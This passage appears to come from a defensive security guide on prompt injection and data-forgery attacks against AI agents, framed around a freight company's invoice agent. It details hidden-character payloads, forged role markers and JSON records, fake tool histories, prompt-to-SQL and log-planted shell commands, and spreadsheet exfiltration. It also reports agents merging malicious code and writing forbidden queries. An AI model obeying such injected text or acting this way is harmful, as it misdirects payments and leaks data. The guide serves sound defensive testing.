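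All of that was conventional invoice fraud. The new part was an instruction for an agent to forward the email, with its PDF unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. The attacker hid the instruction twice, by writing it in tag characters and by placing those characters in a part of the email styled to be invisible.

The instruction did not mention paying anyone. Forwarding an invoice is routine for an email agent, and an invoice sent from the controller's mailbox may look approved. A spending limit such as the example agent's $2,000 would not help, because someone else would make the payment.

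When Sublime tried the email on several models, some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. Trent mentions no company that lost money and no agent that forwarded the invoice. The campaign is good evidence that fraudsters are now writing emails for agents that handle invoices, but it does not yet show that the method makes money.

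Sublime uses the terms "direct" and "indirect" injection in a nonstandard way. In its *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, "direct" injection is meant to make an agent take an action, and "indirect" injection is meant to change a filter's verdict. Both are indirect in the usual sense, because the payload arrives in an email.

### Encoding untrusted text without reserved tokens

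The first repair is to prevent untrusted text from becoming reserved tokens. The application should tokenize the content of each message separately with reserved tokens disabled, which many tokenizers have an option for, and then add the genuine markers. Disabling reserved tokens when tokenizing the finished prompt would break up the genuine markers too.

To test the result, an engineer puts the markers from the model's own template into a dummy invoice, sends it through the production system and checks the token numbers to confirm that no reserved token appears between the start and end of the invoice's content. The test must include the markers that surround tool calls and tool results as well as those that name roles. Zhan and colleagues examined the 400 most-downloaded chat models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. These models use 67 distinct tokenizer configurations. In 33 of the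 configurations, used by 255 of the models, the standard option leaves tool markers intact because the configuration does not declare them as special.

A company that uses a model through a vendor's service usually can't see the token numbers, but it can ask the vendor how the service encodes tool results and test the agent's behaviour. The test should use a harmless request, such as looking up a dummy parcel. The company should send the request by email in the four forms that Chang and colleagues used, and also have a genuine user make it, as Edelman and colleagues did. If the agent looks up the parcel 90 times in 100 for the user and 45 times in 100 for one of the emails, it follows that forged message half as often as a real request.

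Correct encoding fixes the application's bug, but ordinary characters can still mislead the model. Some ordinary tokens have internal representations close to those of reserved tokens, so an attacker can search for them and use them as substitutes. Zhan and colleagues found substitutes in three of the four model families they tested, and on Llama 3.1 the nearest one made the attack work again.

Deleting anything that looks like a marker is a weaker alternative. Chang and colleagues randomly altered a tenth of the characters in their forged markers, enough to defeat a filter that looks for exact matches, and the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models tested. But the forged markers must resemble the real ones fairly closely. When the team rewrote them in lookalike characters from other alphabets, success on gpt-oss-120b fell from 51% to 0.3%.

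Companies that run their own models can also catch remaining attacks with a role classifier, which Edelman and colleagues adapted from one by Ye and colleagues. The application knows the true role of each message, so it can raise an alarm when the classifier labels part of a tool result as a user message. The classifier separated clean conversations from forged ones almost perfectly, although its training conversations consisted of random tokens and contained no attacks. It needs access to the model's activations, which customers of a hosted service do not normally have.

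### Normalising Unicode

The second repair removes invisible characters before the text reaches a filter or the model. Microsoft recommends stripping the Tags block along with zero-width and other invisible characters. The standard Unicode normalisation forms leave tag characters in place, so a programming language's built-in normalisation may not remove them. To test the repair, developers can send emails with a harmless sentence in tag characters to a test mailbox, then read the exact text that the harness gives to the model.

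Invisible characters have to be removed before any filter runs and before the encoding step. If a filter looks for forged markers first, an invisible character in the middle of a marker can hide it from the filter, and removing the character afterwards restores the marker.

Some invisible characters have legitimate uses. Microsoft's first detection rule kept catching harmless emails because the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters. Removing a flag from an email does no harm, but Persian and several Indian languages use zero-width characters in ordinary spelling, so removing those can alter a customer's name or address. The freight company can strip these characters from the copy the agent reads and keep the original for printing labels.

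Tag characters outside those flags should not appear in a carrier's invoice, and they are rare enough in ordinary mail to justify holding a message for review. Microsoft found that most of the harmless exceptions came from email-security gateways, mailbox providers and researchers forwarding or testing such messages.

Normalisation does not change a payload written in ordinary letters, even if the sender has concealed it, for example in white text or a hidden spreadsheet column.

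### Comparing the visible text with the extracted text

The third repair compares what a person would see with what the agent receives. The company's software renders the email or PDF as an image, reads the text in the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and compares it with the text extracted from the file. A sentence that appears only in the extracted text is suspicious. Microsoft's email protection already uses OCR, which lets it analyse the text visible in an image of the message.

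The comparison shouldn't require an exact match, because OCR makes mistakes and legitimate emails can contain hidden text, such as the preview line that mail programs show beside the subject. A practical rule is to ignore small differences and hold the message if a whole sentence is missing from the image. For spreadsheets, software can check directly for hidden rows, columns and sheets, and either leave them out or ask the carrier for a clean copy. Many carriers will have innocent reasons for hiding a column, so treating every case as an attack would annoy them and waste staff time.

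The company could also give the agent only the OCR text, which would keep out most hidden text without a comparison. But one misread digit in an account number could send a payment to the wrong account. It is safer to take amounts and account numbers from the extracted text, check that they match the image, and send any mismatch to a clerk.

Staff can test the agent by preparing several versions of an invoice, each hiding the same harmless request in a different way, and sending them to a mailbox the agent reads. Trent recommends repeating such tests and confirming that the agent neither forwards nor acts on anything. Some versions should be attachments, because a company may clean the body of an email but forget to clean an attached PDF.

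None of these tests catches a payload written in ordinary, visible text, such as the one that got past bunq's filters. An invoice remark that gives new bank details in polite English contains no reserved tokens or invisible characters, and it looks the same on screen as in the file.

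## Testing for forged records and tool results

An attacker can redirect a payment without giving the agent any instruction. Agents also act on information such as who sent an email, whether an invoice is approved, and which account belongs to a carrier. If false information appears to come from the company's own software, the agent may do exactly what its user asked and still pay the wrong person.

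*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called agent data injection. The attacker fills a field that outsiders can write to with text that imitates the delimiters of the surrounding data. The software that stores the field treats the text as a single value, but the model may read part of it as a separate, genuine email, invoice or tool result.

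### A delivery note with an invoice inside it

Suppose an employee asks the example agent to pay every approved invoice for this week's deliveries. The agent looks up each parcel to confirm the goods arrived, and the lookup returns a list of documents in JSON. Each document has a type, a status, an amount, an account number and a remarks field. The company's accounts software sets the status and the account number, while the driver types the remarks on the delivery note.

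One driver types an ordinary remark and then continues with text that imitates the end of the delivery note and the start of another document. The database and the model can now disagree about what the lookup returned:

| | In the database | As the model may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | One delivery note | One delivery note and one invoice |
| Driver's remarks | A long text that includes the imitation | A short comment about the delivery |
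| Invoice status | None, as there is no invoice | Approved |
| Amount and account | None | $1,900, to an account the driver chose |

The driver's text contains no instructions for the agent. Staff requested the payment, the amount is under the $2,000 limit, and paying approved invoices is the agent's job.

The remarks reach the payment run through the parcel record, so anyone testing only the delivery-note row of the inventory would miss this route.

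### The formal statement

Choi and colleagues write a call to the model as LLM(I, D). I is the instruction, which comes from the system prompt and the user. D is the agent data, meaning everything the agent retrieves or generates while it works, and it has two parts:

- D_T, the trusted data, is what a tool or the agent produces by its own logic. It includes field names, the sender that a mail service records for an email, and the name of the tool that returned a result.
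- D_U, the untrusted data, is whatever an outsider can control, such as an email's subject and body.

The attacker can only add text, D_A, to the untrusted part. Choi and colleagues write the result as D_U‖D_A. In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the text had been part of the instruction:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I‖D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it responds almost as if the text had been part of the trusted data:

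LLM(I, (D_T, D_U‖D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T‖D_A, D_U))

The left-hand sides are identical, so the attacker needs no extra access. In the freight example, I is the request to pay approved invoices, D_T includes the status and account number, D_U is the remarks field, and D_A is the imitation invoice. A defence that keeps D out of I does not stop an imitation invoice from moving from one part of D to the other.

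### Why escaping fails against a model

JSON puts text between quotation marks. If the text itself contains a quotation mark, software normally escapes it by putting a backslash in front of it. A parser always treats an escaped quotation mark as part of the text, so the driver's remark cannot end its own field.

A model has no such rule. It infers where one record ends and another begins from the whole pattern of tokens, and an escaped quotation mark still looks much like a real one. Forged records can work even with the wrong characters. When Choi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2, forged records succeeded 41.8% of the time with escaped quotation marks, 43.3% with curly quotation marks and 38.8% with dollar signs in place of quotation marks.

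The completeness of a fake record affected its success rate more than the choice of character did. Fake records with all the expected parts succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for stray fields that did not form a valid structure.

Escaping can also fail because it was designed for another format. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (Rashidi, 2026) examined Handlebars, a common tool for inserting text into prompt templates. By default, Handlebars escapes characters with special meaning in HTML, so it changes angle brackets but not colons, square brackets or the hash signs that mark Markdown headings.

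Rashidi's payloads were instructions with forged role markers, not forged records, but they show the gap. On GPT-4o mini, escaping reduced the success rate of one angle-bracket format from 56% to 12%, but a format built on colons succeeded every time, with or without escaping. Where it applies, HTML escaping may work better than a backslash because it replaces the bracket with a short code, while a backslash leaves the quotation mark in the text.

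### How often forged records succeed

Choi and colleagues first tested models outside any agent, on 157 cases. JSON records such as emails, calendar events and GitHub comments made up 112 of the cases. The other 45 used the simplified text that browser agents make from web pages. The model had to answer a question, such as who sent an email or how many events a calendar contained, and the attack succeeded if the answer used the attacker's data.

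| Model | JSON | Web-page data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web-page attacks had an advantage because the attacker could copy the delimiters exactly, and the browser agents the test was based on do not escape them.

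The researchers then changed the tool results in AgentDojo to JSON and ran a GPT-5.2 agent there. They compared the 935 existing instruction attacks with 108 new attacks that forged trusted data. The instruction attacks succeeded 0.0% to 0.7% of the time across all the defences tested. The forged-data attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no added defence and 50.0% with Llama Prompt Guard 2, a filter for injected text. The filter caught 326 of the instruction attacks but none of the forged records, because they contain no suspicious command.

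Another defence used a model to judge whether each action suited the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 attacks because their actions suited the request. It referred the other 14 to a human, but gave the right reason for only one of them. Only a strict form of data-flow tracking stopped every forgery, and it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

The results are strong evidence that defences against injected instructions miss forged data. However, only nine of the 108 forgeries were in AgentDojo's banking environment, so the results give a poor estimate of how often a payment agent would be deceived by forged data.

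### The "Buy Now" button

The best-known demonstration is on a shopping page. A browser agent's software turns the page into a list of buttons and passages of text, and numbers them in order. It keeps a private map from each number to the real element on the page. Choi and colleagues exploited this on a test site:

1. The attacker posts a product review containing text that looks like another entry in the list, for a "Read More" button. The entry carries the number that the software will give to the real "Buy Now" button.
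2. A user asks the agent to summarise the reviews.
3. The model sees what looks like a button that will reveal more of a review, and asks to click on its number.
4. The software looks up the number in its map and presses "Buy Now".

The attack worked on Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. In *Agent Data Injection*, a short post from July 2026, Choi reports that the attack on Claude ended with a one-click order and still worked with the newer Claude Opus 4.8.

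Claude in Chrome asked the user for confirmation before clicking, but the message named the website and not the button, so the user could not tell that the click would buy something.

The same attack failed against ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser. Atlas gives each element a random identifier when the agent reads the page, so someone who wrote a review last week cannot know which identifier "Buy Now" will have today, and a wrong guess matches no element. The freight company should check whether its own software numbers invoices 1, 2, 3 in the lists it gives the agent, because a carrier could predict those numbers too.

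### False senders and false histories

Choi and colleagues also forged the origin of a message by sending emails whose bodies imitated a second email from someone else. When connected to a mailbox, ChatGPT and Claude named the false sender. An agent told to accept new bank details only from the finance director could therefore follow that rule and still accept them from a stranger.

The most worrying forgery for a payment company is a fake record of the agent's own actions. In a test with three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), an attacker proposed a malicious change to a program. The description of the change contained a fake tool call and a fake result showing harmless code. When the user asked for a review, the agent treated the code as already fetched and read, and merged the malicious version. A forged record of a bank-details check could similarly cause a payment agent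 to skip the real check.

These agents normally ask for approval before they merge, but the approval step didn't help because the explanation on the screen came from a model that had already accepted the false result. A clerk who approves the example agent's payments has the same problem if the approval screen shows the agent's description of an invoice instead of the invoice in the accounts system.

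All of these attacks require some knowledge of the data format, which an attacker can often get from open-source code or by running the agent and watching its output. Formats that exist only on the vendor's servers are harder to learn, though Choi and colleagues extracted several by prompting the models to output them. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reported problems.

### Why structured results still help against instructions

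Despite these results, the evidence on injected instructions suggests that switching an agent from JSON to plain text would be a mistake. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared tool results in free text with the same results in JSON and YAML, another structured format, using simulated environments in which agents complete long tasks. Injected instructions succeeded substantially more often in free text. Mou and colleagues suggest that explicit syntax partly isolates the injected text, making the model less likely to treat it as something to act on.

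*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* found a similar difference when models summarised web pages containing real payloads. Compliance peaked at 8% when the models received plain text, and fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when they received versions that preserved the page's structure.

Both findings can hold because the attacks depend on different mistakes by the model. Every attack in ToolHazard was an instruction, so the model had to mistake content in D for content in I. Field names and quotation marks help the model recognise that a sentence is part of a remark and not a request from the user. A forged invoice is meant to be read as data, so the model only has to mistake content in D_U for content in D_T. The model relies on the same field names and quotation marks to tell D_U from D_T, and the attacker can imitate them.

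The difference between complete and incomplete forgeries supports this explanation because it shows that structure affects models' behavior. The explanation remains an inference, since nobody has tested both kinds of attack in the same set of formats. Free text would not prevent forgery, since Choi and colleagues also fooled coding agents with plain-text comments, where the only delimiters to copy were bold type and line breaks.

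ToolHazard also gives reason to doubt that the 0.7% figure means instruction injection is solved. In its tests, GPT-5 followed one familiar form of injected instruction about 1% of the time, but five other forms succeeded between 33% and 59% of the time. The model and environments differed from those in Choi and colleagues' tests, but the gap suggests that the near-zero rates are partly due to the use of old payloads.

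The freight company should therefore keep its tool results in JSON and test separately for forged records.

### Running the test

A tester can begin with questions, since they take little effort and move no money. The tester puts a harmless imitation record into each untrusted field of a test database, then asks the agent how many invoices a shipment has, who sent an email, or what status a document has. Each question also needs a run without the imitation record, because some wrong answers will be ordinary errors. In Choi and colleagues' tests, models answered only 81% to 85% of the JSON questions correctly without an attack.

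The test set should include an extra item in a list, a false value for an existing field, and a false tool result. It should also include imitations with slightly wrong punctuation, because testing only exact copies would make a system that blocks only those look safer than it is. Mou and colleagues found that instructions worked better in the last writable field of a tool result than in earlier ones. It is unknown whether the same is true of forged records, but remarks fields often come last, so it is worth testing forged records both there and in earlier fields.

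The tester should then run whole tasks with a dummy payment system and use ordinary code to check whether money went to the account in the forged record. If a clerk approves payments, the test should include the approval screen, because a clerk who sees only "Pay approved invoice, $1,900" has nothing to check it against.

### Random identifiers and field names

Randomisation is the easiest fix to add. For web pages, the software replaces sequential numbers with random identifiers, as Atlas does. For JSON, Choi and colleagues added six random characters to the end of every field name and told the model to trust only fields whose names ended in those characters.

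Forged JSON records then succeeded at most 3.0% of the time, and forged page elements never succeeded unless the attacker had the right identifier. Accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed for the GPT and Gemini models. On JSON, however, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 81.2% to 74.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 83.9% to 78.6%.

The identifiers have to stay secret. When the attacker guessed them correctly, forged page elements succeeded between 60% and 100% of the time. Forged JSON records succeeded at most 3.0% of the time even with the correct ending, but Choi and colleagues do not explain why, so it would be unwise to rely on that result. The software should generate new identifiers for each run. An invoice number cannot serve as the random identifier because the carrier that issued the invoice knows it.

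In the full agent tests, randomisation reduced the attack success rate only from 49.1% to 28.7%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra transaction in a total. The agent included the item even though its field names were wrong. The driver's forged invoice is this type of attack, because staff asked the agent to pay every approved invoice on the list.

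The payment tool can close much of this gap if it accepts only an identifier. In the shopping case, a wrong identifier had no effect because software had to look it up before acting. Similarly, if the example agent can only request payment by giving an invoice's random identifier, and code supplies the amount and account, the forged invoice has no identifier that works. This doesn't protect an answer that the agent writes itself, such as a weekly total for the finance department, so code should calculate that total from the database.

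### Separate channels for trusted fields

The harness can also stop mixing trusted and untrusted values in one record. It might give the agent the status, amount and account number from the accounts system in one short block. It could then return the driver's remarks in a separate tool result, or only when the task requires them.

In *SudoBench*, Siu, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with and without a label above each document. The harness added the label, which showed the author's name and whether the system had verified it. The system prompt told the model to refuse instructions from unverified documents and ignore any such labels inside a document's text. In scenarios where the right answer depended on who the author was, models carried out 56% of unauthorised requests without the labels and 9% with them.

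Siu and colleagues then put forged text into the documents. False author labels worked in 8 of 150 runs, and false statements about the user's permissions worked in 17 of 150. Neither worked on six of the ten models. But each model had only 15 runs per forgery, so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 18%. The forgeries were also the simplest possible. Siu and colleagues conclude that labels can inform the model, but that a check outside the model must enforce the refusal.

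The models also failed to carry out 37% of authorised requests when they had both labels and a list of permissions, and 39% when they had neither, so the extra information was not the cause.

The main difficulty is engineering, because someone has to determine, for each field, whether the company's software sets the value or copies it from an outsider. Many ready-made connectors return both kinds of value in a single object. The harness may also fail to show the model who sent a message. Siu and colleagues examined four related open-source agent runtimes, and none gave the model a stable identifier for the person who had sent a message.

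### Stripping delimiters

Removing quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields leaves an attacker fewer characters to forge a record with. Choi and colleagues found that this reduced attack success rates to 0.0–3.0% on JSON and 0.0–26.7% on web-page data.

It also damaged ordinary work more than randomisation did. Correct answers fell from 81–85% to 68–72% on JSON, and from 98–100% to 67–81% on web pages. Many characters can pass for a delimiter, so the software has to remove a wide range of them, including some that appear in web addresses and file paths.

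For the freight company, the harm from stripping special characters depends on the field. Drivers rarely need curly brackets to report a wet pallet, so stripping them from the remarks field would do little harm. A part number or street address may need its punctuation, so here too the company should print labels from the original text.

### Fetching the record again

The strongest defense against the driver's forged invoice is to check that the invoice exists. Immediately before a payment, ordinary code takes the invoice's identifier, fetches the record from the accounts system, and reads the status, amount and account number with a parser. The parser already treats the driver's whole text as a remark. If no invoice matches, the code stops the payment.

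Programmers already recommend a fresh check for a related problem, in which a record changes after a program checks it but before the program acts on it. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a paper on this weakness in agents, includes a prompt that rewrites the user's request so that the agent confirms the current state immediately before acting. A prompt is not enough against forgery, because a model given a false tool result may treat the check as already done. Code therefore has to run the check every time, whatever the agent's history appears to contain.

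An extra database query per payment adds almost no overhead, but it helps only if the company has a reliable record to consult. The company has one for invoices that its own staff have approved, and its mail server has one for the sending address of each email. The company may have none for a carrier's new bank details if they arrived in the body of an email. Fetching that email again would only return the same claim, so someone has to confirm the details by calling the carrier on a phone number the company already had.

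## Testing for text that gets run as code

Unlike a forged invoice, inserted code can do damage without misleading the model, because an interpreter can run it. The example agent passes text to several interpreters when it looks up parcels in a database, fills in email templates and exports orders to spreadsheets. Some companies also let an agent run commands in a shell, a program administrators use to control a computer.

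### Code as disguise and code as cargo

Attackers disguise instructions as code to make the model more likely to treat them as authoritative. A carrier might write an invoice remark in the style of a configuration file, with a setting that exempts its invoices from checks. No program executes the setting, so the attack works only if the model acts on it. In *Words Become SQL*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) describe a more elaborate disguise, in which the attacker imitates a finished database session with a command, an empty result and an answer confirming success. The model then tends to continue the pattern by writing the same command for real.

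A model can pass code to an interpreter just by copying a customer's remark accurately into an email. If the company's software pastes that remark into the email template itself, the template engine evaluates any expression in the remark. Keeping the template fixed and passing the remark to the engine as a value prevents this.

The two uses need different tests. To test for disguise, the tester writes the same harmful request once in ordinary prose and once as configuration text, and compares how often the agent complies. To test for cargo, the tester puts a harmless expression, such as the sum of two numbers, into a field and looks for the total in the agent's output. The model could have done the arithmetic itself, so the tester also has to check the interpreter's log to confirm that the expression ran.

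### From a parcel query to a database command

Suppose a customer logs in to the chat and asks where parcel 88213 is. If the model writes the database queries, this is what happens:

1. The software around the model builds a prompt from the customer's question and a description of the database's tables and columns.
2. The model writes a query, such as `SELECT status, remarks FROM parcels WHERE parcel_id = 88213`.
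3. The software sends the query to the database, using the agent's account.
4. The database checks that this account may read the table, and returns the row.
5. The software adds the row to the prompt, and the model writes either an answer or another query.

A dishonest customer can interfere at step 1 with a question that leads the model to write a different query. That query may look normal. Without the condition after WHERE, a request for one parcel becomes a request for all of them, which a manager might have good reason to run. A dishonest driver can interfere at step 5, because the remarks return to the model and can influence the next query.

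This attack is called prompt-to-SQL injection. A team in Lisbon first examined it in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks* (2023), using LangChain, a popular framework for building such agents. The published version, *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (2025), tested whether rules in the prompt would prevent it. One rule prohibited changes to the database, and another limited each user to their own data. Attacks on GPT-3.5 got past both rules in all 20 attempts. To get past the second rule, the attacker only had to claim to be someone else.

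The team also planted text in a job advertisement stored in the database. When an honest user asked about jobs, the agent replaced another user's email address with the attacker's, which would let the attacker reset that user's password. The agent then ran a second query to answer the question, so the user who asked noticed nothing. Two hired analysts later attacked five real open-source applications, with up to three hours for each, and found weaknesses in all five.

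### Newer models and rules in the prompt

Those models are now obsolete, but newer ones are still vulnerable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, planted 25 SQL payloads and 25 payloads of Python or shell code in the data read by DB-GPT, an open-source agent that analyses databases. (This is a different group from the Wang of the *Landscape* survey.) They ran the agent with four models and counted any unauthorised effect as a success:

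| Model | Planted SQL | Planted Python or shell code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24% | 68% |

GPT-5.2 did worst on SQL and best on other code, so a company can't solve the problem by choosing the model that scores best on one of them. Among commercial services, planted SQL worked 24% of the time on Google's BigQuery agent and in none of 25 attempts on Databricks' agent, though the true rate on Databricks could still be as high as 11%.

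Models also break access rules when nobody is attacking them. *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (Fei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of the tables, columns and operations that a user's role allowed, followed by an ordinary question. The right response was sometimes a query and sometimes a refusal. GPT-5 wrote a query that broke the rules in 10.5% of cases on one set of databases and 17.8% on a harder set. Some models correctly reasoned that a request was forbidden, then wrote the query anyway.

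### Why parameterised queries are not enough

Parameterised queries protect only queries that a programmer wrote in advance, so they don't help when the model writes the whole query. The database receives a single well-formed command, with nothing to mark which parts a stranger influenced. Pedro and colleagues ruled out the usual tools for cleaning SQL for the same reason. The following three measures still work because they limit what any query can do, whoever influenced it.

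**A read-only account** makes the database reject any command to change or delete data, whatever led the model to write it. One of the five applications in the Lisbon study, Dataherald, blocked such commands in its own code, and the analysts could not alter its data, though they could still manipulate its answers. Removing write permission from the database account is safer than relying on a filter that inspects queries. Pedro and colleagues cite published vulnerabilities in which attackers got around supposedly read-only database tools.

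A read-only account can still read everything and run a query that never finishes. In one test by Wang and colleagues, a query that combined two tables of 13.8 million rows each left an agent unresponsive for 30 minutes. The account therefore also needs a limit on how long its queries can run.

With **row-level permissions**, the database adds a condition to every query so only the current customer's rows come back, even if the model requests all of them. The application must take the customer's number from the login, and the model must not be able to set or change it. Otherwise a customer can again get someone else's rows by claiming to be that person. For databases without this feature, software can rewrite each query to the same effect, which took less than two milliseconds in Pedro and colleagues' prototype.

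Row-level permissions can confuse an honest customer. A query about someone else's parcel returns no rows and no error, so the agent may state that the parcel does not exist. The tool should instead return a message that the account has no parcel with that number.

With **fixed query templates**, a programmer writes each lookup in advance, and the model only chooses one and supplies the parcel number. Parameterised queries are effective again because the value goes into a fixed query. Pedro and colleagues recommend this over letting the model write SQL. The agent can answer only the questions that someone anticipated, but most questions about parcels cover the same few things, so a dozen templates would probably be enough for the freight company.

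### Counting the exposed customer records

Many companies connect an agent to the database through one shared account that can read far more than most of its users may see, according to Wang and colleagues. Suppose the freight company does this and has 40,000 customers. The table shows the most that a single successful attack on the parcel-query chat could achieve:

| The agent's database access | Customers whose records it can expose | Customers whose records it can change |
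|---|---|---|
| Full-access account | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Read-only account | 40,000 | 0 |
| Read-only account limited to the customer asking | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed template for parcel status | 1, and only the fields in the template | 0 |

With the limited account, a dishonest customer gains nothing because the only exposed record is their own. If the payload is in a driver's remark, the exposed record belongs to the honest customer who asked, but the attacker still needs a way to get it out, such as a link in the agent's answer.

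One customer's record can contain many people's details. An online shop that has sent 600 parcels has up to 600 recipients' addresses in its rows. The fixed template is still useful with row-level permissions in place because it can leave those addresses out.

The runs that pay invoices and change addresses also look up parcels, but no customer makes the request. The company can limit these runs' access by task, so that a run paying an invoice can read only the parcels listed on that invoice. If it limits access only in the chat, a stranger's email could still expose all 40,000 customers through the payment run.

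Totals need separate care if customers may ask for statistics about everyone's parcels, because subtracting two permitted totals that differ by only one customer reveals that customer's figure. Wang and colleagues found that attacks combining permitted queries worked against every open-source agent they tested.

The best way to test these permissions is to query the database directly, without the model. A tester connects to a copy of the database with the agent's own account, set to dummy customer A, then tries to read customer B's parcels and change a delivery address. The database applies its permissions by fixed rules, so a few refused queries are better evidence than hundreds of failed prompts. The test account needs to be the same type as the live system's because permissions can depend on account type. In PostgreSQL, for example, row-level rules do not by default apply to the account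 that owns the table, and developers often connect with that account.

### Commands planted in cloud logs

A shell is more dangerous than a parcel database because it can run almost any program on the machine. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that read cloud system logs and repair faults. Software often logs the input that caused a failure, so anyone who can trigger an error can write to the log. A customer of the freight company could do this by entering a malformed address in a web form.

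Shah prepared 42 logs and error reports. Of these, 32 contained a planted command, and 10 described ordinary faults as a control. Eight models read each of them five times under each of three system prompts. The main prompt told the model that it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. The test software intercepted every command before it could run, and counted a hijack when the first dangerous command was an exact copy of the planted one. It also counted trials with any dangerous command at all. These are the results for five of the models under the main prompt, from April 2026:

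| Model | Ran the planted command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on ordinary logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Llama's result is partly due to its tendency to run commands that it finds in logs, whether or not an attacker put them there. Sonnet never copied the planted command, but it wrote dangerous commands of its own in 19.4% of the attacks and in none of the 50 control trials, so the planted text probably influenced it despite the 0% result. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not validate the method, so some of the commands counted as dangerous may have been harmless.

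The most effective payloads disguised the commands they carried. GPT-4o resisted a crude payload labelled as a system override in all five trials, but it ran the command in all five trials of another payload, which cited a made-up operating procedure by number. Microsoft's and ProtectAI's input filters each caught one of the 32 payloads and Google's caught none, although the filters detected the same payloads outside the log format.

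When the system prompt told the models to report their findings without fixing anything, verbatim execution fell below 2% for every model except Llama, which still ran 30% of the planted commands. If an agent only needs to report, the company can go further and give it no shell. Shah similarly points out that an agent that can only read logs cannot run an attacker's command, whatever the log contains.

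### Formulas in exported orders and invoices

Spreadsheet programs can also run text as code. When a clerk opens an exported list of orders, the program may treat any cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. OWASP's *CSV Injection* lists five other characters that can have this effect: plus, minus, the at sign, a tab and a carriage return. A customer who enters a formula as the company name can therefore reach the finance department's computers through an agent that only copies the name. The formula might send the contents of other cells to the attacker or exploit a flaw in the spreadsheet program.

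MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of software weaknesses, suggests removing the leading equals sign or not executing formulas from untrusted sources. Removing only the equals sign is not enough, because OWASP lists five other risky characters. Checking only the start of each field can also miss a formula, since a comma or quotation mark inside a field can start a new cell. Removing all six characters would damage ordinary freight data, because credit notes contain negative amounts and international phone numbers begin with a plus sign.

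A better approach is for code to check that amounts are valid numbers and to export names, phone numbers and remarks in a real spreadsheet file with those cells marked as text. Y-Security's *Testing for CSV Injection* (2026) recommends checking that a repair still works after someone saves the file in Excel and opens it again. The check matters because clerks often save a spreadsheet as a plain CSV file, which does not keep the marking. A harmless formula that adds two numbers is enough for the test.

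An agent that edits spreadsheets can also write the formula itself. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes an attack on Ramp's financial spreadsheet agent. The user imported a table of industry statistics that contained hidden instructions in white text on a white background, then asked the agent to compare the statistics with the company's confidential figures. The agent followed the instructions and inserted a formula that loaded an image from the attacker's server, with the confidential figures in the image's URL. When the spreadsheet requested the image, it sent the figures to the attacker. Ramp fixed the flaw on March 16, 2026.

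PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of this kind of product, found nearly the same weakness in Claude for Excel. That agent did ask for approval, but the request did not show the formula. Anthropic added a red warning that shows the whole formula when the formula could contact an outside server. According to PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, a payload in one sheet could affect workbooks across the user's account, even if the user had made approval mandatory. A member of OpenAI's security team wrote on Hacker News that the company had responded by removing the model's ability to write Apps Script, the programming language built into Google Sheets.

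Removing the ability is more dependable because it doesn't require a busy clerk to understand a formula. The freight company can do the same by having code reject any agent-written formula that contacts an outside address. In *Claude for Excel*, Anthropic advises using the product only with trusted spreadsheets and not with files from vendors. That would exclude carriers' rate tables, which are probably the spreadsheets the freight company would most like an agent to read.

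### Sandboxes for agents that write code

Some agents write and run short programs, for example to compare the rates of 30 carriers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) explains that such programs need a sandbox more than database queries do, because Python can do almost anything on a computer, while SQL is specialised and databases have their own access rights. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach. It should have three properties:

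- **No network.** The program cannot send data out or download more code.
- **No credentials.** The sandbox contains no database passwords, payment keys or login tokens. Software outside it fetches the required rows and copies them in as a file.
- **A short life.** The company destroys the sandbox after each task, along with anything a payload left behind.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that isolation helps. They made 150 attempts to hijack each of four open-source agents. DB-GPT ran its code in a Docker container, a common form of sandbox, and no attack escaped it, though 11.3% affected the container itself. On the other three agents, between 2.7% and 9.3% of attempts reached the host computer, the network or files outside the workspace. Some of these attempts created scheduled tasks that would repeat the attacker's actions indefinitely, which is a good reason to keep sandboxes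 short-lived.

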